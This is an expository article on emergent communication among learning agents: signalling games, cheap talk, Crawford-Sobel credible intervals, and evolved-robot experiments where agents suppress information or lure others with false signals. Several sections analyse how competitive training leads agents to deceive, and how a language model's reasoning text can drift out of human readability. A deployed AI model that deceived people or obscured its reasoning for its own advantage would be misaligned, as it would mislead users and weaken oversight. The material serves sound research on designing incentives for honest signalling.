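# Emergent communication under competitive pressure and its misalignment with the shared task

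## How learned signals arise, and how they can stop serving the group

Emergent communication is signalling whose meanings arise through learning or selection and are not given in advance. Researchers give a population of artificial agents (simulated robots, small neural networks and, more recently, language models) a way to affect what the others perceive, such as a light, a sound or a string of symbols, and reward the agents for how they do at a task. If signals help the agents earn reward, the agents may come to use them consistently, and an observer can then work out what each one stands for. The philosopher David Lewis published the basic model in 1969, and biologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers have since taken it up.

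Much of this research gives every agent the same reward. Aligning communication with the shared task is harder when training favours agents that outperform others. The shared task is the outcome on which an outside judge rates the whole group, such as the total food it collects. A signal can spread because it benefits its sender, regardless of its effect on that total. Signalling is misaligned if it was shaped by some members' advantage and the group would do at least as well at the shared task with the channel silenced.

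### How an arbitrary symbol gets a meaning

In Lewis's game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and must choose an act. In the version described in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (Skyrms, 2008), each state has exactly one correct act, and both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise. The signals have no meaning at the start. With two states (food on the left, food on the right) and two signals (red, blue), the players can coordinate perfectly by using red for left and blue for right, or the reverse. Both arrangements give the same score, so which one arises is a matter of chance. Lewis called any such perfect arrangement a signalling system.

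*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes learning with urns. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls for the two signals, and draws a ball to decide what to send. The receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls for the two acts, and draws a ball to decide what to do. After a success, both players put back the ball they drew and add another of the same kind. Suppose every urn starts with one ball of each kind, the food is on the left, the sender draws red, and the receiver happens to go left. The sender's "left" urn now holds two reds and a blue, and the receiver's "red" urn holds two lefts and a right. This chance success raises the probability of success the next time the food is on the left from 0.5 to about 0.61 (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2).

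Neural networks learn in much the same way, but they adjust connection weights instead of numbers of balls. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) describes the usual set-up, in which the sender sees an object and composes a message, and the receiver must pick that object out from among distractors or reconstruct it. The weights start at random, so the first messages are noise. Training then adjusts the weights to make success at the game more likely.

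A pair that reaches a signalling system tends to stay there, because anyone who deviates alone does strictly worse. This makes the system an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, no rare alternative can invade. The game also has pooling equilibria, in which the sender ignores the state, and the receiver ignores the signal and always picks the act that suits the most likely state. Neither gains by changing alone. Pooling is not evolutionarily stable, however, because a mutant sender that shows a different colour does just as well as the rest, so nothing drives it out. Skyrms shows that this instability does not guarantee that evolution will reach a signalling system.

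In the replicator dynamics, a model of how whole populations change, a strategy's share x of the population changes at the rate x(W − W̄), where W is the strategy's average payoff and W̄ is the average over everyone. With two equally likely states, almost every starting mix ends in a signalling system. If one state is much likelier than the other, or if the game has three states, signals and acts, some starting mixes end with senders that fail to distinguish the states, and in simulations the share of such mixes is not negligible. A little mutation helps in some cases but not in others. Reduced payoffs from using signals can make matters worse. In one example, sending one of the signals reduces the payoff by 0.3, attending to signals reduces it by 0.1, and the rarer state occurs a third of the time. Ignoring the channel is then evolutionarily stable.

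All of this happens under complete common interest, meaning that sender and receiver rank the possible outcomes alike. A channel that carries no information is therefore weak evidence of conflict, because the agents may never have found a code.

### Learning, selection, and the step from cue to signal

The urns model learning within a lifetime, in which the same agent changes its behaviour after reward. Under selection across generations, an individual need not change. Agents that score well leave more copies of their genome (in a simulated robot, typically the list of numbers that sets its network's connections), and mutation introduces variation. In *The rise and evolution of a referential code*, Chrupała (2026) classifies the field's models partly by this difference, with a separate category for codes that change as each generation learns them from the last. In his own model of bee-like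 agents, selection acts on whole colonies.

Much of the theory applies to both evolution and learning, since the replicator dynamics also describe a limiting case of reinforcement learning. But the difference matters in practice. In *Language Evolution in Swarm Robotics*, Cambier, Miletitch and colleagues (2020) point out that robots whose signals evolved before deployment keep those signals afterwards, whereas robots that continue negotiating words while they work can adapt them to new surroundings. Agents that continue learning can also acquire new signals after testing has ended.

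Selection also has trouble starting a signalling system, because sending a signal and responding to it are each useless without the other. Cambier and colleagues note that either trait on its own may be neutral or harmful, so selection can easily remove it before the other appears. The usual way around this is a cue, which is something an agent does for other reasons that happens to inform others. A signal, by contrast, is behaviour that agents learned, or that selection favoured, because of its effect on those who perceive it.

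Smit (2016), in *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication*, gives the example of a dog baring its teeth. A dog has to uncover its teeth to bite, so animals that noticed the movement could flee or threaten back in time. Selection on both sides then turned the movement into a threat display, a process biologists call ritualization. The definition of a signal that Smit adopts is stricter than the one above, as it also requires that the receiver's response evolved to be affected by the signal. This separates signals from coercion, such as a push, where the sender's behaviour evolved for its effect but the receiver's response did not evolve to be affected by it. *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication* supports the view that signals need an existing behaviour to start from, as communication in its simulations emerged only from pre-existing actions or pre-existing reactions.

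In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) observed a cue evolve into a signal. They evolved 40 populations, each of 1,000 sender-receiver pairs, for 25,000 generations on a circular track with a nest and five foraging sites. Only one site held food in any trial, and only the sender could perceive it. Both agents' success depended on how long the receiver spent at the food near the end of the trial. The sender could emit a signal of varying strength while inside the nest, and the researchers expected the strength to indicate which site held the food.

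Receivers came to rely on when the signal began rather than on its strength, because a sender returning from a nearby site reached the nest earlier. When the researchers shifted the signal's start, performance fell in 38 of the 40 populations. When they held its strength constant, performance barely changed (0.471 against 0.472), so someone who inspected only strength would have concluded that these agents did not communicate. Populations that evolved without communication scored about 0.2. On average, performance first rose clearly above that level only 1.4 generations after arrival times began to vary with the location of the food. Populations whose senders had to move at a fixed speed did evolve a code based on strength, and it worked better (0.510), but they took 42 times as long to evolve a working code.

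### Two foragers with different interests

In the experiments described so far, sender and receiver gain together. Their interests can also conflict, and their signals may be cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect rewards, bind nobody and cannot be verified. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a review of the field, notes that agents can lie under these conditions and that theory does not guarantee meaningful communication once incentives diverge.

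To illustrate the conflict, suppose food lies at one of two sites, left or right, with equal probability. Only the sender knows which, and it always goes there to feed. If it feeds alone, it gets 10. If the receiver comes too, each gets 7. A receiver that goes to the empty site gets 0. The sender can show a red or a blue light before they set out, and the receiver has learned from earlier training to take red to mean left and blue to mean right.

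| What happens | Sender | Receiver | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence: the receiver guesses | 8.5 | 3.5 | 12 |
| Honest signal, and the receiver follows it | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| False signal, and the receiver follows it | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Any signal, and the receiver ignores it | 8.5 | 3.5 | 12 |

The silent row averages the payoffs from two equally likely guesses. One gives the sender 10 and the receiver 0, and the other gives each of them 7. The group total is highest with honesty, lower with silence and lowest with the false signal, but the order is reversed for the sender's own payoff.

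If each agent is instead rewarded only for its own food, a sender that shows blue when the food is on the left gets 10, while an honest one gets 7, so false signals spread. Receivers keep following the light at first because they have no reason to stop. If a fraction h of signals is honest, following earns a receiver 7h on average, which beats the 3.5 from guessing as long as h is above one half. Below that, a receiver does better to ignore the light.

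The receiver would do better still to read the light backwards. If every signal were false, blue would always appear when the food was on the left, and a receiver that learned this would find the food every time. A code in which every sender lies is therefore just the other signalling system. Once receivers reverse their reading, senders gain by reversing their signals, and this cycle can continue for a long time. It can settle only where the colour carries no usable information about the food. There the sender gets 8.5, the receiver 3.5 and the group 12, the same as with no light.

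The sender then has no incentive to return to honesty. While the receiver ignores the light, an honest sender earns the same 8.5 as any other, and if the receiver starts heeding it, the honest sender drops to 7. The code with the highest total is therefore not evolutionarily stable here. Smit reports the same reasoning about animal threats: in a group whose members all signal their intentions reliably, a cheater that always signals attack wins every contest and spreads. He concludes that a signalling system lasts only if it benefits both sides.

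### Useful, suppressed, deceptive and manipulative signals

Signalling is useful for the shared task when it raises the group total above what the group would get without signalling. The honest light raises the total by 2.

Suppression means withholding or scrambling information because sharing it would lower the sender's payoff. In our example, suppression earns the sender 8.5 instead of 7, and the group gets 2 units less. The sender can leave the light off or choose its colour at random. It must do the same whether the food is on the left or the right, because a light that stays off only when the food is on the left is as informative as a red one.

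A deceptive signal draws a response that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. The false light is deceptive as long as the receiver trusts it, because the sender gains 1.5 over silence and the receiver loses 3.5. Deception in this sense requires no intention, so agents with very simple minds are capable of it. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *From Cues to Signals*, studied digital prey that could evolve to look like poisonous or poison-free prey. A harmless animal that looks poisonous exploits a response that predators acquired because the warning was usually true.

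Manipulation is any influence or transfer of information that leaves one side worse off than silence would. Deception is manipulation by the sender, but receivers can manipulate too. *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021) reserves the word communication for exchanges from which both sides gain, and counts a sender that ends up worse off than under silence as manipulated by the receiver. The honest row of the table therefore counts as manipulation, since the sender gets 7 instead of the 8.5 it would get under silence. This use of the term identifies who has a reason to close the channel, though it sounds perverse when the receiver has only gone where the food is. It also covers cases in which the sender cannot close the channel. For example, the sender has to walk towards the food, so if the receiver learns to watch which way it sets off, switching off the light does not help and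 both get 7.

Manipulation leaves one side worse off than silence would, whereas misalignment concerns the group's result, so either can occur without the other. The receiver that watches the sender's direction manipulates the sender but raises the total to 14. If competition has led to a light that no longer carries information, neither side is worse off than under silence, but the light is still misaligned because the group has a channel and gets nothing from it.

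None of this applies to a purely zero-sum game. If the sender's solitary meal were 14 instead of 10, the total would be 14 whether or not the receiver found the food. Signals could then move food from one forager to the other but not change the total, so there would be no shared task for them to be misaligned with. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), another review, remarks that negotiation is of no use in such games. In a zero-sum match between two teams, though, each team still has a shared task. The original payoffs are more troublesome for a designer because the two foragers want opposite things and the group loses 4 units of food whenever the sender gets its way.

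### Language drift

A separate and common worry about agents that invent their own signals is that people won't be able to read them. When the agents start from a human language, this problem is called language drift. Their messages move away from ordinary usage while they keep succeeding at the task. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) demonstrated it with two translation systems that passed English to each other as an intermediate step. Fine-tuning them by reward changed that English dramatically. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) describe dialogue agents whose language slowly loses syntax and meaning when they are trained only on task completion.

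Drift can occur without competition. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses a single language model that writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and is rewarded only for the answer. Because the reward puts no pressure on the reasoning text, the paper can prove that this training sets no upper limit on drift, whereas training on a fixed set of example texts does. In the paper's experiments, reward-based training produced more drift than training on examples when the task required behaviour the original model lacked.

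They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best reward a model can reach. But the proof does not show that the reasoning itself has to become unreadable, because their measure of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that only becomes more certain of the right answers counts as drifting. Lu and colleagues reduced drift in a translation game by periodically retraining the agent to imitate a freshly tuned copy of itself, and task completion also improved.

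In the food example, two foragers whose words drifted from "left" and "right" to "zop" and "mim" would still collect 14 between them. If one forager instead says "left" when the food is on the right, the total falls to 10. Someone reading the transcripts would worry about the first pair but not the second. The two problems can also occur together, since a sender may scramble its messages to keep food to itself. Scrambled messages look much like drifted ones, so the food count is then a better guide than the transcript.

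## Working out how much honest signalling the payoffs allow

In the food example, the sender and the receiver disagree completely about where the receiver should go, and no honest code survives. Many conflicts are milder, and a designer can often work out from the payoffs, before training any agents, how much a sender could credibly tell a receiver. The standard model comes from an economics paper, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In the model, the sender knows something the receiver does not, and the receiver's action determines how well both of them do. Crawford and Sobel looked for Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. They showed that in equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)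 "Strategic Information Transmission"*, later corrected the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

### A scout that wants more workers

Suppose a scout robot finds a site whose food supply is a number m between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A dispatcher sees only the scout's message and decides how many workers to send, on the same scale. The dispatcher does best by sending exactly m. The scout's payoff gives more weight to its own site, so the scout does best if the dispatcher sends m + b, where b is the scout's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the number sent and its ideal number.

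Exact reports cannot last here. If b is 0.05 and the dispatcher takes every report at face value, a scout that sees 0.40 will report 0.45 and get its ideal. If the dispatcher learns to subtract 0.05, the scout will report 0.50, and so on. Coarse messages are more stable because the scout cannot exaggerate by a small amount. If it can send only "low", "medium" or "high", sending "high" may bring far more workers than even the scout's ideal.

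According to lecture slides from Columbia University, an equilibrium requires that the scout's message be its best choice given how the dispatcher responds, that the dispatcher's action be its best choice given its beliefs, and that those beliefs follow from the scout's strategy by Bayes' rule. A dispatcher that learns only that m lies in a certain interval should therefore send the midpoint. A scout whose m falls exactly on the cut between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or a scout with m just to one side of the cut would switch messages.

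Call three successive cuts x, y and z. The dispatcher sends (x + y)/2 after the lower message and (y + z)/2 after the upper one. The scout at y wants y + b, so it is indifferent only if y + b lies halfway between those two numbers:

y + b = (x + 2y + z)/4, which rearranges to z − y = (y − x) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length L, N intervals fill the scale when NL + 2N(N − 1)b = 1. Since L must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

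With b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the scout can credibly distinguish at most three. The lowest has length 0.4/3, or about 0.133, and the others are 0.2 and 0.4 longer, which puts the cuts near 0.133 and 0.467. The dispatcher responds to the three messages by sending 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733. A scout that sees 0.40 wants 0.45, so it truthfully reports "medium", which leaves it 0.15 short, because "high" would overshoot by 0.28. "High" covers the widest interval because it is the message scouts are tempted to send.

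*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the same model as a benchmark for the honesty of language models. It gives the receiver's average loss, which is the variance that remains after the message, as the sum of the cubed interval lengths divided by 12. For a bias of b = 0.05, the loss is about 0.016, compared with 1/12, or about 0.083, without a message. The table applies the formula to other biases.

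| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Cuts | Remaining variance | Reduction compared with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.031 | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

At b = 0.20, the scout can still send two messages, but they only separate the poorest tenth of sites from the rest. At b = 0.25 and above, nothing it says is credible.

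The scout suffers from this as much as the dispatcher does. Its average loss is always the dispatcher's loss plus b², so with b = 0.05 it loses 0.018 in the three-interval equilibrium, 0.086 in silence, and only 0.0025 if it always reports exactly and the dispatcher believes it. Averaged over all sites, the scout would prefer to be bound to honesty, but each time it sees a particular site, a slightly higher report would reduce its loss. The sender in the food example would refuse to be bound, because it gets 1.5 less from honesty than from silence.

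The number of intervals is a maximum, and the agents may use fewer. Pooling, which economists call babbling, is always an equilibrium here too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which matches game theory concepts with their reinforcement learning counterparts, pairs babbling with a channel that the agents ignore.

### Small networks on a circle

When Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues published *Emergent Communication under Competition* in 2021, they knew of only negative results on whether competing agents would learn to communicate under standard reinforcement learning. They varied the level of conflict smoothly by placing the agents' targets on a circle.

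The sender sees its own target, an angle drawn at random, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver sees only the symbol and chooses an angle. The receiver's target lies b degrees further round than the sender's, and each agent's loss is the angle between the receiver's choice and its own target. Their targets are the same at b = 0, while at b = 180 their losses always add up to 180, so one agent can lower its loss only by raising the other's. Both agents were small neural networks with two hidden layers, and each learned from its own loss alone over about 480,000 games. The researchers tried values of b from 0 to 180 in steps of 30. If the symbols carry no information, the receiver's choice misses each target by 90 degrees on average, for a total error of 180 degrees.

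The lowest total error the researchers could reach rose with b. In the milder conflicts, it was below the total error without communication, which showed that agents with partly opposed interests can learn to communicate without special incentives. Once b reached about 120 degrees, information transfer became erratic and negligible. Even at b = 0, the agents did not reach the best possible score, which the researchers attribute to the limited vocabulary and unstable training.

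Part of the rise in error would occur even with perfect communication, because the two targets are b degrees apart and the two errors must add up to at least b. The fairer measure is how much of the available improvement, 180 − b, the agents obtained. When the targets were 120 degrees apart, the agents could have reduced their total error by 60 degrees but reduced it by almost nothing, so communication did collapse there. The results come from the best of 100 training configurations at each level of conflict, averaged over five random seeds. They show what such agents can learn, and a designer's first attempt could easily do worse. The outcome also depends on the kind of message, since continuous messages let the receiver do better while the sender does worse.

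The results match Crawford and Sobel's theory less closely than the researchers suggest. On the scout's scale, each interval can be 4b longer than the last because the scale has a bottom end, where the first interval can be short. A circle has no such end. The same calculation applies, since the receiver still picks the middle of an arc and the sender still compares distances, but each arc would have to be 4b shorter than the one before it all the way round, so the first arc would have to be shorter than itself. Therefore, if the receiver gives one definite answer to each symbol, as it did in this experiment, no informative code is an equilibrium for any b above 0.

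Yet the agents did pass information. The researchers did not work out the equilibria of their game, but studied codes that were still changing. They mention that their runs generally never converged to one policy, even though the losses stayed low. Their result is probably better read as information transfer between agents that keep adjusting to each other.

More recent theory examines which equilibria a learning algorithm can settle on. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) studies Crawford and Sobel's game with Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth. In a benchmark case without bias, the game has a fully revealing equilibrium, a babbling one and many in between. Q-learning cannot settle on a policy if some small local change would raise the sender's payoff, which rules out many of the equilibria that carry little information, including babbling.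 This does not imply that the algorithm must end up revealing everything. The result is encouraging about whether agents that agree will develop a code, but it does not show how much conflict the code would survive.

### When the acts have no natural order

Intervals need a scale, so no single number b describes the conflict when the receiver has to choose between digging, guarding and moving on. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) proposed a measure, C, that needs only each side's ranking of the acts in each state. When the states are equally likely, C is the share of pairs of acts, counted across all states, for which sender and receiver prefer the same act. It runs from 0, where the rankings are reversed in every state, to 1, where they are identical.

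*Common Interest and Signaling Games* (Martínez and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) works through a game with three states and three acts, which gives nine pairs to check. The sender and receiver disagree on two pairs in the first state, none in the second and two in the third. They agree on five of the nine, so C is about 0.56. In the food example C is 0, because the sender always wants the receiver at the empty site. It would still be 0 if a shared meal were worth 9.9 to the sender and a solitary one 10. C is easy to compute because it uses only rankings, but for the same reason it cannot distinguish a trivial conflict from a serious one.

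To see how well C predicts communication, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez generated 1,500 random games at each of C's ten possible levels, with payoffs between 0 and 99. They searched each game for equilibria in which the receiver's acts carry information about the state. The share of games with at least one such equilibrium rose steadily with C. The true shares may be higher, because the search algorithm can miss some equilibria. Every game also had equilibria in which the receiver used no information.

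Even at C = 1, the share stayed below 100%, because in about one game in nine the same act is best in every state and the receiver has no use for signals. The researchers measure this separately, as the degree to which an agent's ranking of the acts changes with the state. If the receiver's ranking hardly changes, it can do without signals. If only the sender's ranking hardly changes, some games with intermediate common interest still allow a compromise in which the receiver gets part of the information it wants.

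More surprisingly, a few games at C = 0 had informative equilibria. In these, the sender makes a message ambiguous by sending it in one state and sometimes also in a second. The act that would tempt the receiver in the first state would be very bad for it in the second, so the receiver chooses an act of middling value to both players. In one such game, the receiver's acts carry 0.67 bits of information about the state, out of a possible 1.58. But that equilibrium is fragile, because the receiver loses nothing by switching to a strategy that uses no information.

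Evolution may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Martínez and Godfrey-Smith therefore ran 15 million simulations of populations of senders and receivers under the replicator dynamics, again with 1,500 games at each level of C. Across the ten levels, the share of runs that ended with communication had a correlation of 0.999 with the earlier share of games with an informative equilibrium. Counting equilibria is therefore a good guide to what evolution does over a large collection of random games, but a designer has just one game, which may behave quite differently from the average.

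### Information in populations that never settle

In about ten thousand of the runs at C = 0, signals still carried information when the simulation stopped. None of these runs was approaching an informative equilibrium, although some of the games had one. Most had entered lasting cycles.

One of these games shows what sustains a cycle. Senders always send message 1 in state 3, never in state 1, and sometimes in state 2. When few senders use it in state 2, message 1 reliably indicates state 3, and receivers increasingly respond with an act that gives them a payoff of 62 in that state and the sender only 15. But the same act gives the sender 99 in state 2, so more senders start using message 1 there. The act gives the receiver just 1 in state 2, so receivers move away from it, and the cycle starts again. The information that acts carry about the state stays between 0.67 and 0.69 bits throughout.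 Part of it is stable because message 1 always rules out state 1.

Elliott Wagner had already found something similar in a zero-sum game in 2012. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues explain in *Some dynamics of signaling games* (2014) that no signalling equilibrium is possible in this game, but that the replicator dynamics can keep the two populations moving chaotically, with signals that carry varying amounts of information.

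An equilibrium analysis leaves this out because it covers only points at which nobody has a reason to change. When senders and receivers keep reversing their codes, as in the food example, no code is permanent, but senders take time to abandon a code that receivers have learned to exploit. The signals can therefore remain informative as long as neither side catches up.

Small populations can depart from equilibrium for a different reason. Huttegger and colleagues describe a game in which the sender always wants the receiver to choose "high", while the receiver wants to choose "high" only in the high state, which occurs 40% of the time. In the only equilibria, the signals carry no information and the receiver always chooses "low". The sender then averages 0.48 and the receiver 0.6. With honest signals they would average 0.88 and 1, but a sender that always induced "high" would get 1, so honesty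 is not an equilibrium.

The researchers modelled a small population that replaces one member at a time, usually with a copy of a successful member and very rarely with a mutant. Under strong selection, the population spends 57% of its time signalling perfectly and only 19% in equilibrium. Honest signalling takes over a silent population more easily than cheating takes over an honest one, because moving from silence to honesty raises both payoffs by 0.4, while a cheat in an honest population gains only 0.12. The share of time spent signalling falls as the population grows, so a designer who sees honest signals in a small trial may lose them when scaling up.

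The cycles and chaos at C = 0 look less robust. When Martínez and Godfrey-Smith added mutation to their model, no run at C = 0 ended with communication. In one of the chaotic games, perfect signalling kept returning only because strategies could recover after becoming extremely rare. It disappeared when the researchers treated any strategy rarer than one in ten billion as extinct. Real populations of agents are far too small to contain strategies that rare, although mutation could reintroduce them.

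Signals can also carry information without helping the group. In the food example, let p be the share of trips, over a long period, on which the receiver finds the food. The sender then averages 10 − 3p and the receiver 7p. The receiver can secure p = 1/2 by guessing at random, and the sender can hold p at 1/2 by choosing the colour at random. If both learn to do at least as well in the long run as they would with these strategies, p must be 1/2. The group then averages 12, the same as it would without a light, even if the colour predicts the location of the food most of the time.

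### What to compute before training

The calculation should start with the average payoff each side gets when the receiver chooses its best act without a message. The next step is to calculate the same averages when the sender signals honestly and the receiver uses the signals as well as it can. If either side does worse with honest signals than with none, as the food sender does, it has a reason to block the channel, and the designer should expect suppression. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude from a negotiation game that agents with nothing to gain from communication should not be expected to learn it.

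Honest signalling can fail even when both sides would gain from it. With b = 0.3, honest reports would save the scout and the dispatcher 0.083 each compared with silence, yet no message is credible. The designer therefore also needs to know how much a single sender would gain by lying while receivers still trust the signals. This gain is up to b², or 0.09, for the scout and 3 for the food sender.

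If the acts lie on a scale and the bias is roughly constant, the interval formula gives the most that honest signalling can achieve in equilibrium. If the acts have no order, C gives a rough idea of the odds of honest signalling, and for a small game a designer can search for the equilibria directly, as Godfrey-Smith and Martínez did. It also helps to check whether the receiver's best act changes with the state. The group total should be listed with the two individual payoffs for each equilibrium, because an outcome can be better for both sides than silence and still fall well short of what honesty would bring.

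Simulating the payoff table with the intended population size and mutation rate takes little compute and can then show whether the strategies settle. If they cycle, the average payoffs over many generations are more informative than the final state of the population. The equilibrium figures are still a useful benchmark after training. *Truthful AI Advisors* points out that a sender that distinguishes more intervals than the formula allows is transmitting more information than it would in any interval equilibrium of the model. This may be because the sender has not yet learned to exploit the receiver, in which case further training could make its signals less honest.

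This analysis must use the payoffs that training acts on, which may differ from those in the task description. Suppose a shared meal gave each forager 12, more than the 10 the sender gets alone. The two would then have complete common interest, and honest signals would be stable. But if selection copies whichever forager is ahead, training acts on the difference between their payoffs, which is 0 after a shared meal and 10 in the sender's favour when the receiver goes to the empty site. The sender then does best by misleading the receiver, even though the group collects 10 instead of 24.

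## Choosing whether selection rewards individuals or groups

The same payoffs can favour honesty or deception, depending on how the designer turns scores into offspring. The designer can score and copy either individuals or whole groups, and this choice is called the level of selection. Relatedness, written r, is how much more genetically alike group members are than random members of the population, from 0 for unrelated agents to 1 for clones. Both are hard to manipulate in living animals, but a designer who evolves robots in a simulator can set each one separately.

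### Hamilton's rule in the food example

In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping another at one's own expense. *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) states the rule as follows: a behaviour that lowers the helper's fitness by c and raises the recipient's by b spreads when rb − c > 0. Fitness is roughly the number of copies an individual leaves. A gene for helping can spread even though its carrier loses fitness, because the recipient may carry the same gene, and r measures how much more likely the recipient is to carry it than a random member of the population.

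In the food example, suppose the number of copies each forager leaves rises in proportion to the food it eats. Selection then acts as if the sender added r times the receiver's payoff to its own. The table shows the result for a receiver that follows the light whenever there is one.

| Relatedness r | Honest signal (7 + 7r) | Silence (8.5 + 3.5r) | False signal (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 8.5 | 10 |
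| 0.25 | 8.75 | 9.375 | 10 |
| 3/7 (about 0.43) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 10.25 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 12 | 10 |

The sender does best with honesty when r exceeds 3/7 and with deception when r is below that. Each time the receiver finds the food, the sender loses 3 and the receiver gains 7. This happens on every trip under honesty, half of trips under silence and none under deception. Because the policies differ only in this frequency, honesty has the same threshold against both alternatives. The receiver benefits from finding the food at any relatedness, because it gains 7 while its partner loses only 3.

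The group total counts the receiver's food in full, as if r were 1. When r is between 0 and 3/7, honest signalling would raise the total, but selection among individuals works against it. If the designer instead scores each pair by its total and copies both members of the best pairs, honesty does best even when the two foragers are unrelated.

Hamilton's rule assumes that selection is weak and that costs and benefits simply add up. Waibel and colleagues tested it in simulated foraging robots and found that altruism depended on relatedness, cost and benefit, as the rule predicts. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a review, describes the task, in which robots could push small tokens to a nest alone or join others in pushing large tokens that were too heavy for one robot. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which was best for their own scores,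 while related robots worked together on the large ones at a cost to themselves.

Whom the agents compete with also matters. The weighting by r works if each forager competes for places in the next generation against a large population. If the two foragers compete only with each other for a single place, any food the sender gives the receiver strengthens its one rival, which can cancel the advantage of helping a relative. Mitri (2009) notes in her thesis, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, that theorists have found this cancellation in populations whose members live near their relatives and compete with them locally.

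### Ten robots, one food source and room for eight

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, varied both the level of selection and relatedness in one experiment. Each population consisted of 100 colonies of 10 simulated robots. Each colony foraged in an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light that the robots could see from anywhere, but the robots could tell them apart only within 25 centimetres. Over ten one-minute trials, a robot gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

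Every robot also had a ring of blue light that it could switch on without penalty. As in the food example, a signal that helped its receivers could leave the sender with less food, because only eight robots fitted around the food and they sometimes pushed each other away. Each robot had a very simple controller, in which thirty connection weights encoded in the genome linked ten sensor inputs directly to the two tracks and the light. The first generation had random weights, so those robots could neither steer nor recognise food.

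In each generation, 200 of the 1,000 robots became parents. Under individual selection, these were the 200 highest-scoring robots in the whole population. Under colony selection, they were all the members of the 20 colonies with the highest average scores. The researchers mixed and mutated the parents' genomes, then formed new colonies, either from ten copies of one genome (r = 1) or from ten different genomes assigned at random (r = 0). They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 500 generations. For each combination, they also evolved control populations with the blue lights disabled.

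In three of the four combinations, colonies with working lights did better than their controls, by between 7.1% and 16.7% according to Mitri's thesis. Clones gained under both kinds of selection. When selection picks individuals, a robot that loses its place at the food to a clone loses nothing genetically, because both carry the same genome. Unrelated robots gained under colony selection, where a robot becomes a parent only if its colony does well. Either high relatedness or colony selection was therefore enough for useful signalling.

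With unrelated robots under individual selection, the lights lowered colony performance by 4.7%. In all 20 replicates, robots tended to light up when they were far from the food. In 17 of the 20, other robots were still drawn to blue light, although one would expect them to learn to avoid or ignore it. To test for this attraction, Floreano and colleagues placed a robot half a metre from a stationary robot with its light on and checked ten time steps later whether the first robot had moved closer.

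The researchers explain this by the order in which the two behaviours probably evolved. Early robots switched their lights on and off at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there than elsewhere, and selection favoured robots that moved towards it. Once the others were following blue light, a robot could draw them away from the food by lighting up elsewhere. In a separate experiment, robots that had to emit light at random evolved an attraction to it, which supports the first half of this account. The attraction weakened significantly over the last 200 generations, so the receivers may have been slowly catching up. Two years later, after a closer analysis of such populations, Mitri concluded that the robots were concealing information rather than deceiving each other.

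The 4.7% loss is small and would have been easy to miss, because performance in populations with lights still rose greatly over the 500 generations. A designer would have seen the loss only by comparing these populations with ones whose lights were disabled.

Colony selection works less well when colony members are unrelated. Among the controls without lights, unrelated robots under colony selection performed worst, clones under colony selection performed best, and the two individually selected treatments came in between. Floreano and colleagues attribute this to differences in how efficiently selection worked. A poor forager in a good colony becomes a parent along with the nine better foragers, and when members are unrelated, the next generation splits up successful teams. Group scoring can therefore make signalling useful and still slow the evolution of other behaviour. Cloning avoids the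 problem because a colony's score then measures one genome.

### Between strangers and clones

Many groups are neither clones nor complete strangers. Mitri, Floreano and Keller, in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, kept individual selection and the same foraging task but varied relatedness across five levels. Each group had eight robots, with room for six at the food, and 30 populations evolved at each level for 500 generations. They defined relatedness as the chance that a robot receiving a signal is a clone of the sender. A group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third has a relatedness of 0.25, because 14 of its 56 possible sender-receiver pairs are clones. Six clones and two strangers with different genomes give 0.54, and seven clones and one stranger give 0.75.

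To measure reliability, the researchers divided each robot's field of view into quarters and calculated how much the amounts of blue light in them revealed about the direction of the food. Their index runs from 0, when the light reveals nothing, to 1, when it always indicates the direction. Both reliability and performance rose with relatedness (correlations of 0.58 and 0.64). Performance increased significantly between relatedness values of 0 and 0.75 but did not differ significantly between 0.75 and 1. A designer may therefore be able to include a few unrelated agents with little loss of performance, at least in this task.

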